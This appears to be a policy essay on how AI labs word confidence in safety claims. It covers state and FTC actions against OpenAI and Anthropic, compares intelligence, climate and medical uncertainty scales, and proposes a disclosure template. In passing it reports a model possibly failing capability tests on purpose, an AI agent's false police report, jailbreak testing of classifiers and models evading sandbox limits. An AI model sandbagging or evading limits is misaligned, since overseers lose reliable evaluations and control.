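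OpenAI replied that it had built protections for minors into its products, including a tool that predicts users' ages. In the statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*, it said that users whose age "we are not confident" about get the more protective version by default. "Confident" is more informative here than in most safety claims because low confidence leads to a specific action. Readers would still need to know what level of confidence OpenAI requires before the tool treats someone as an adult, and how often the tool is wrong.

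Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately in their own courts, alleging that ChatGPT coaches users to harm themselves and others, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, objected that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and encourages violence. The Arizona Attorney General's Office also made deception the central charge in the title of its announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*.

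OpenAI responded that its protections for young people led the industry and that "no system can be perfect". Both points could be true and the states could still win, because a product can be safer than its rivals but less safe than its maker told the public. The possible cost is large. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

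An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News on 30 September that the agency is also investigating. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies involved. ABC News described the inquiry as one into unfair or deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The FTC hasn't accused either company of breaking the law.

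Two weeks later, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios. An unnamed source told Axios that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Investigators could then compare each company's marketing claims with the evidence it had at the time. The source also said the FTC planned to make executives testify about their products. When asking executives what "robust" meant, FTC lawyers would have the companies' internal documents, which legislators at most hearings don't have.

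On 12 November the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits brought a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses, under the same Unfair Competition Law that Bonta used. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents beyond Hugging Face, such as an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want a court order, not penalties. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Regulators want to hear candid remarks like Altman's that it could "go quite wrong", and this suit could discourage labs from making them.

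### More precise or more silent?

Under these laws, a lab takes less legal risk by publishing "our safeguards are robust" than "our safeguards stop 95 percent of attacks", because a court may dismiss the first claim as puffery, while the second can turn out to be false. Suppose the lab sees a 10 percent chance that its figure is wrong and that a court would then order it to pay $50 million. Publishing the figure has an expected cost of $5 million, which the lab will accept only if the figure is worth at least that much in trust or sales. Under SB 53 alone, where the maximum penalty is $1 million, the expected cost would be at most $100,000. That is too little to deter a large lab from publishing the figure or to make it check the figure much more carefully.

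Companies have reacted to legal risk in this way before. In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled that Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as advertising, which left it open to a suit for false statements. In response, Nike withheld its next corporate responsibility report. It settled the case in 2003, and in 2005 it published a report that named more than 700 factories. The threat of liability explains little of that later disclosure, since campaigners had demanded the list for years.

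*Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (Skinner, 1994) found that companies tended to announce good news about earnings as a figure or range and bad news in qualitative terms. Skinner also argued that fear of lawsuits encourages companies to release bad news early. If AI labs behave similarly, they will admit to problems but describe them vaguely. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) found that technology firms published more forecasts after Congress gave companies more protection from lawsuits over them in 1995.

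But a lab with strong evidence has a reason to be specific even when it might be sued. A figure it can prove sets it apart from rivals that can say only "robust", and the rule on substantiation makes it risky to publish a figure without support. If officials came to expect figures, they would treat a vague claim as a sign of weak results, so even a lab with mediocre results would have reason to publish them. That inference works only if readers know that the lab has a figure to withhold, and they often don't, as with the incidents that OpenAI left off its public list.

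That list also shows the weakness of punishing labs only for what they say. California can contrast the 27 incidents OpenAI published with a total of more than 80 because OpenAI published some of them. A lab that had published none would have given the state less to call misleading, unless it had also assured the public that its tests were secure.

Liability is more likely to make labs precise when they also have a duty to speak. SB 53's duty to publish summaries of risk assessments does little to make them precise, because a lab can meet it in vague words. The EU's fines for incomplete answers make silence risky too, but only once the Commission has asked. If labs had to publish the number of tests, failures and known incidents, their lawyers could remove much less detail.

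Until such a duty exists, how precisely labs state their confidence will depend largely on which cases prosecutors bring. If prosecutors sue over careful estimates that turned out slightly wrong, labs will replace estimates with vague words like "robust". Labs will have less to fear from publishing an honest figure and its basis if prosecutors concentrate on reassuring statements that a lab's own records contradicted at the time.

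## Vocabularies that keep outcome, evidence and commitment apart

Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and doctors have long had to tell decision-makers how likely something is and how good the evidence for it is. All three professions now have written rules that separate the two. People don't always follow these rules, and they weren't designed for companies that assess their own products, but AI labs could borrow a good deal from each profession.

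### Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required checks on whether US intelligence reports express uncertainty properly, according to the National Intelligence University (2024). Analysts now follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that is better known as ICD 203.

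ICD 203, the US directive on standards for intelligence analysis, requires analysts who state a likelihood to use a term from a table of seven bands, which run from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 percent). Analysts may also state their confidence in a judgement, which can depend on the logic and evidence behind it and on how well they understand the topic. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst might write, "A foreign company will probably release a model this year that can design new viruses. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one informant." The first sentence gives the likelihood of the outcome, 55 to 80 percent, and the second describes the evidence.

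Where appropriate, analysts should also name indicators that would change their judgement, such as the company cancelling its order for computer chips. Labs would gain a lot from copying this rule, because readers would know in advance what would count against a claim.

ICD 203 has no grade for commitment. Analysts must not let a policy preference influence their judgements, and the president decides whether to order a strike.

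The scheme's main weakness is that it doesn't define "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence. According to a 2019 paper by the National Intelligence University, agencies came up with their own criteria. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources, but some also considered how many assumptions the analyst had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be trying to deceive them. Most reports seemed to end up with "moderate".

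Senior readers complained that the confidence statements were confusing. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a senior intelligence official, ordered separate statements of probability and confidence in the president's daily briefing. ICD 203 extended the rule to all the intelligence agencies in 2015, but the agencies were still issuing new guidance on confidence levels in December 2018.

An analyst can have little direct evidence for a conclusion and still be nearly sure of it, because general knowledge makes every other explanation implausible. Even the university's paper is therefore open to dispute where it calls it nonsensical to write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then claim low confidence. Michael Hayden told President Bush something very similar about the reactor at al-Kibar, and it made sense.

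In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with using a percentage for the probability of a judgement and a separate letter for confidence in the sources. It later dropped the experiment.

### The climate panel's three scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells authors writing for the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, to start by rating the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. Authors then combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". If they can also put a probability on the finding, they can express that probability as a likelihood term with a fixed range.

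How much an author should state depends on how much scientists know. If they barely understand what drives a variable, the author gives only the ratings of evidence and agreement. If they know the variable will rise but not by how much, the author adds a confidence level where possible. If they can give a range, the author should include a likelihood if the evidence allows one. If they can work out a full probability distribution, the author should publish it, including the unlikely extremes. Authors may not write "about as likely as not" to mean they don't know.

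The panel and the US intelligence agencies use many of the same likelihood words for different ranges:

| Term | US intelligence | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| "Very likely" | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| "Likely" | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| "Unlikely" | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| "Very unlikely" | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Lowest term | "Almost no chance", 1–5% | "Exceptionally unlikely", 0–1% |

An event with a 40 percent chance is "unlikely" to a US intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. The climate panel's ranges also overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Overlapping ranges suit a lab that knows only an upper bound on a failure rate. System A, which passed all 100 of its tests, could have a failure rate anywhere from zero to about 3 percent. The panel's "very unlikely" covers that whole range, but no term in the intelligence vocabulary does.

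Neither table is much use for catastrophes, because neither distinguishes between probabilities below 1 percent. A 1 percent chance of disaster each year adds up to about 18 percent over 20 years, yet the panel's table allows the term "exceptionally unlikely" for the yearly risk.

The rule for combining the scales causes more trouble than the words themselves. Writers can omit the confidence level when confidence is high or very high, so "likely" on its own should imply good evidence, but a reader who doesn't know the rule won't know that. Two teams can also start with the same ratings for evidence and agreement and choose different confidence levels.

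The panel's authors disagree about what the scales mean. Kause and colleagues cite interviews in which some authors treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others used confidence to judge the quality of a likelihood estimate. An official who reads "very likely" is getting an overall verdict if the author is of the first kind, but may be getting only the output of a climate model if the author is of the second.

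In their own survey, 81 percent of physical scientists said they followed the guidance always or very often, compared with 50 percent of engineers, but only 16 physical scientists answered. Experts also find it hard to assign a confidence level when evidence and agreement conflict. In the survey, 14 percent of experts gave no confidence level for a finding with robust evidence but low agreement, compared with 3 percent when both ratings were high.

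### Medicine's separate grade for action

Doctors have to act on evidence, so the scheme their guidelines use also grades recommendations for action. Panels that write treatment guidelines in many countries use this scheme, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Suppose a panel is considering a drug that seems to prevent five strokes a year in every 1,000 patients and to cause two serious bleeds. Panels list such effect sizes in a table beside the certainty of the evidence for each one, according to summary points that the online forum HIFA (2025) reposted from the *BMJ*, a medical journal.

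Certainty has four levels. *Comparison of clinical practice guidelines methods to reach diagnostic test recommendations* defines "high" as meaning that the panel is very confident the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" as meaning that the true effect is likely to be substantially different from the estimate. A panel can therefore have high certainty that a drug has no effect.

Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and evidence from observing patients starts at "low", as *Co-produced evidence-based recommendations for cascade screening and secondary prevention* explains. The panel can raise the rating of observational evidence, for example if the effect is very large or grows with the dose. It can lower any rating for five reasons, each of which has a counterpart in AI testing:

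| Reason to lower certainty | What it could mean for an AI lab |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The lab wrote the test that its own model passed |
| Inconsistency | A bug bounty finds no universal jailbreak, but a government institute makes progress towards one |
| Indirectness | Testers send single messages, while real attackers hold long conversations |
| Imprecision | The lab runs 100 tests for a harm that might occur once in 10,000 uses |
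| Publication bias | The lab publishes the tests that went well |

Finally, the panel makes a recommendation. According to *Core GRADE 7*, it is strong if the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones and conditional if the balance is less clear. Patients might reasonably disagree about whether to accept two bleeds for every five strokes prevented, so a conditional recommendation would probably suit the example even if the evidence were excellent.

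GRADE guidance discourages strong recommendations based on weak evidence, but panels often make them. Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, examined eight Irish national guidelines and found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations were based on low or very low certainty evidence, or on no studies.

Some of these were reasonable, because GRADE recognises five situations that can justify a strong recommendation on weak evidence. One is a threat to life. The World Health Organization strongly recommended the drug oseltamivir for avian influenza on indirect evidence, since the disease kills many patients and doctors had no good alternative. Another is a possible catastrophe, which can justify a strong recommendation against a treatment. Chong and colleagues set aside recommendations with no studies behind them and could fit 55 of the remaining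 78 to one of the five situations. None of the guidelines had used these situations to explain its choices.

A lab that applies strong safeguards because it can't rule out a catastrophe has a similar justification. It could not easily use the same argument to justify releasing a model on weak evidence, unless withholding it also risked lives.

Panels that rely on consensus more often give strong advice on weak evidence. In *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) studied US guidelines on heart disease and cancer that use grading systems similar to GRADE. When the evidence on heart disease was weak, consensus panels made strong recommendations 58 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for panels using a more formal review of the evidence. Of the 115 strong recommendations that the consensus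 panels based on weak evidence, 113 favoured a treatment or test. If labs behave the same way, agreement among executives will make labs more willing to release models even when it adds no evidence.

These failures also support grading evidence and recommendations separately, because the separate grades let researchers count the mismatches. If the guidelines had just called each treatment "recommended", researchers would have had to review the studies again to find the 96 weak cases.

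| Scheme | Outcome | Evidence | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 | Likelihood, in seven bands | Confidence, with undefined levels | None |
| Climate panel | Likelihood, in overlapping ranges | Evidence, agreement and confidence | None |
| GRADE | Size of each effect | Certainty, in four levels | Strength of the recommendation, in part |

GRADE only partly covers commitment, because the panel advises other people and doesn't take the drug itself or pay compensation if the advice is wrong. A lab judges its own evidence, acts on it and profits from the result, so it would need to say more about what it is doing and what it stands to gain or lose than any of these schemes requires.

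### Proposals for AI

The easiest reform would be for labs to adopt one of the existing tables of likelihood terms, so that officials would know what range a lab meant by "very unlikely". Labs might also stop using phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", which appears in Anthropic's August risk report but in neither table. But a shared table would standardise only the terms for how likely an outcome is, so a lab could still use "very unlikely" correctly about a disaster after an afternoon of testing.

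*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) focuses on evidence. It proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, require authors to list every safety claim in a paper, along with its scope, its uncertainty and the materials needed to check it. The rule would cover conclusions such as "safe enough" but not test scores that an author doesn't use to justify a release.

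Authors who shared more could then make stronger claims. If they published everything needed to repeat a test, they could draw ordinary scientific conclusions from it. If publishing would be dangerous, they could show the materials to a confidential panel and make a strong but qualified claim. If they could show nobody, they could still mention the result, but not use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or fit for release. Because this would be a conference rule, it would affect system cards only if labs or regulators copied it.

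Vishwarupe and colleagues quote a conclusion from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio: "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct". The quotation gives the direction of the change, but not its size or a grade for the evidence. Under the climate panel's rules, a finding like this should have a confidence level where possible. Bodies that review AI research for governments, including the UN's scientific panel on AI, are better placed than labs to assign these levels because they don't sell the models they assess.

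Other choices have no scientific answer, such as OpenAI's decision to count a model's refusals as successes when testing what it could do. Martino Lena proposes that the EU AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where developers must make value judgements. Each lab would state its decision at each point and the principle behind it. The office could compare the answers and ask why one lab differed from the rest, but it wouldn't prescribe them. This would help most with commitment, because a decision to release a model depends on many such judgements. A lab could still give bland answers, and the office would need staff to read them.

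Auditing the documents could show where a claim is incomplete. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) scores safety claims from 0 to 4 in eight categories, such as scope, threat model and monitoring after release. Safeguards and residual risk count most, at 18 of 100 points. The auditor separately rates confidence in the evidence as high, medium or low, because a well-organised document can rest on tests that nobody outside the lab has seen.

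Samadi tried the method on OpenAI's promise to publish test results for major releases. The promise scored 3 for scope and 3 for its decision rule, but only 2 each for threat model, capability evidence and safeguards. Its weighted total was 38.5 of the 66 points available in those five categories. The weights are approximate, as Samadi acknowledges, so the separate scores are more useful than the total, and a lab can use them to see which part of its claim to improve.

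### A template with blanks

A lab could combine these ideas in a short form and fill in one copy for each main safety claim in a system card.

| Blank | What the lab writes | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model version, and which safeguards are running | Scope |
| Use | Who will use it, for what and how often | Scope |
| Harm | An event that an outsider could recognise | Scope |
| Estimated rate, with bounds | Failures per use or per year, or "no estimate" | Outcome |
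| Evidence and its gaps | The tests, who ran them, their results and what they left out | Evidence |
| Action taken | What the lab has done because it believes the claim | Commitment |
| What would reverse it | A specific result, and what the lab would then do | Commitment |

The last blank adapts ICD 203's rule about indicators. The lab should also follow the directive by putting the estimated rate and the evidence in separate sentences. It may omit the value for any blank, but it must then write "not measured" or "withheld" so that an official knows whether to ask for a test or for the result.

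Labs have already published parts of what the template asks for. In the three rewritten claims below, "not public" marks what is missing.

OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that the model's default settings provide "a robust baseline for risk mitigation". In the template, this becomes:

> When customers use GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for coding with its default settings, it has no network access and can edit files in only one workspace. We estimate that it gets around these limits in (not public) of uses. This estimate is based on (not public). Customers can loosen the settings, and (not public) percent of them do. We have released the model with these defaults, and will tighten them if (not public).

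The rewritten version is more useful than the original even with four blanks, because it describes what the settings do. It also shows that the original gave no figure that readers could check to support "robust".

In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI ruled out a High level of ability in AI self-improvement:

> When our staff use GPT-5.3-Codex for AI research, the chance that it can match a capable mid-career research engineer is (not public). It did about as well as its predecessor at reproducing changes to our code, and slightly worse on 20 problems that had each taken one of our teams more than a day. It may have failed some of these tests on purpose, as it sometimes did in an outside evaluator's tests of other abilities. We are not applying the safeguards for High, but would if the model scored above (not public).

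OpenAI had published most of the evidence in this case. The missing cut-off score matters most, because without it nobody can tell how far the model fell short of High.

Anthropic promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers":

> Skilled attackers find universal jailbreaks for known biological and chemical weapons at a rate of (not public) against our current classifiers, and (not public) against the ones we first deployed. Testers found none in more than 3,000 hours against a prototype or 1,700 hours against a successor, but the two tests used different questions. The classifiers run on (not public) percent of our traffic. We will maintain or improve them. If we broke this promise and the safety risk was material, we would tell our board and might tell the public.

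The commitment is fairly complete, since the policy describes what happens after a breach. But it depends on a comparison of two rates, and neither is public, so an official would have to ask for both before deciding whether Anthropic had kept the commitment.

### False precision and gaming

Some engineers would object that nobody can honestly put a number on the chance that a model causes a catastrophe. They would say that a lab required to give a number would invent one, and officials would trust it too much. The template addresses this by having labs give bounds and by allowing "no estimate", much as the climate panel lets authors grade the evidence without giving a probability. Using words instead of numbers doesn't avoid the problem, since critics of intelligence reports have complained that "moderate confidence" also conveys false precision, according to the National Intelligence University.

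The reply is weakest for rare disasters. Honest bounds might range from one in a million to one in a hundred, which would do little to help an official decide whether to act. Statistical bounds also cover only random variation in testing, not the chance that the lab misunderstands how attacks happen. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate this second kind of uncertainty.

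A lab could also fill in every blank truthfully and still mislead. Suppose its filter fails 3 percent of the time, and it runs 20 batches of 100 tests. The chance that at least one batch has no failures is about 62 percent. If the lab published only that batch, its form would list no failures and an upper bound on the failure rate of just under 3 percent, while the full set of 2,000 tests would include about 60 failures.

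Regulators could prevent this by making labs register tests before running them and report every result. They could also define the harms themselves, so that a lab couldn't choose one it was sure to avoid. Vishwarupe and colleagues close a similar loophole by applying their rules to any paper that reports a test of certain dangerous abilities, whatever the result. But a lab knows its model's weak points better than a regulator does, and can register only the tests it expects to pass. Regulators would need outside testers with access to the model to find the weak points those tests miss.

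### Secrecy and lawsuits

Labs have good reasons to keep some details private. The questions in a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and details of faster research methods could help a rival. Most of the template covers less sensitive information, such as the number of tests and failures, and a lab could show the rest to a regulator or a confidential panel.

Even a failure rate can help an attacker, though, by showing roughly how many attempts to make. Limiting a lab's claims to what others can check also has a drawback, because the most secret evidence is sometimes the best. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research. If the limit had been strictly applied, Anthropic would have had to present a well-supported conclusion as a weak one, and an official might have underestimated how fast the company's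 research was progressing.

Company lawyers would probably object most to the last blank. A court may treat "robust" as puffery, but "we will withdraw the model if the failure rate passes 8 percent" is a promise the lab could be sued over. A lab can reply that careful figures protect it too. California's SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a form that lists the gaps in the evidence is harder to call misleading than one that hides them. But state prosecutors can sue under consumer laws without that exemption, as California has done, so lawyers would press for a limit of 20 percent instead of 8. Legislators could reduce this pressure by protecting honest estimates from lawsuits, as Congress did for company forecasts in 1995, though the same protection might also shield careless labs.

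### Drift and useful vagueness

Experience with ICD 203 suggests that people will go back to using confidence terms loosely whatever the rules are. US intelligence agencies must train analysts every year and regularly review their reports against the standards, yet analysts still came to use "moderate confidence" out of habit. If labs had to grade their evidence with a single word, they would probably also come to use one grade by default.

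The template relies more on counts than on grades, and a count such as "4 failures in 2,000 attempts" can't become a habitual phrase the way a grade can. The definition of a failure can still change, as Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak did between its tests of the prototype classifiers and of a successor. A regulator could require labs to keep each definition for a set period and, whenever they change it, report results under both the old and new definitions. This would make testing more expensive and might tie labs to outdated tests, because attackers change their methods faster than regulators change their rules.

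Negotiators sometimes need vague words. The six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to "aim" for independent board members to meet to check compliance, but they might not have agreed to promise it. The EU's Code of Practice leaves each lab to write its own criteria for an "acceptable" risk. If the drafters had insisted on a figure, fewer labs might have signed, and the AI Office would now receive fewer test results.

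The template allows for this because labs report what they measured and did, and nobody has to agree on what is acceptable. A treaty or code could stay vague about the limit while the reports under it were exact. But exact reports would make the disagreement hard to ignore. If a lab reported that its filter let through 5 percent of attacks and called this acceptable, an official who had assumed that "acceptable" meant less than 1 percent would have to object or back down. Either could end a voluntary agreement that had lasted only because nobody had compared the two figures.
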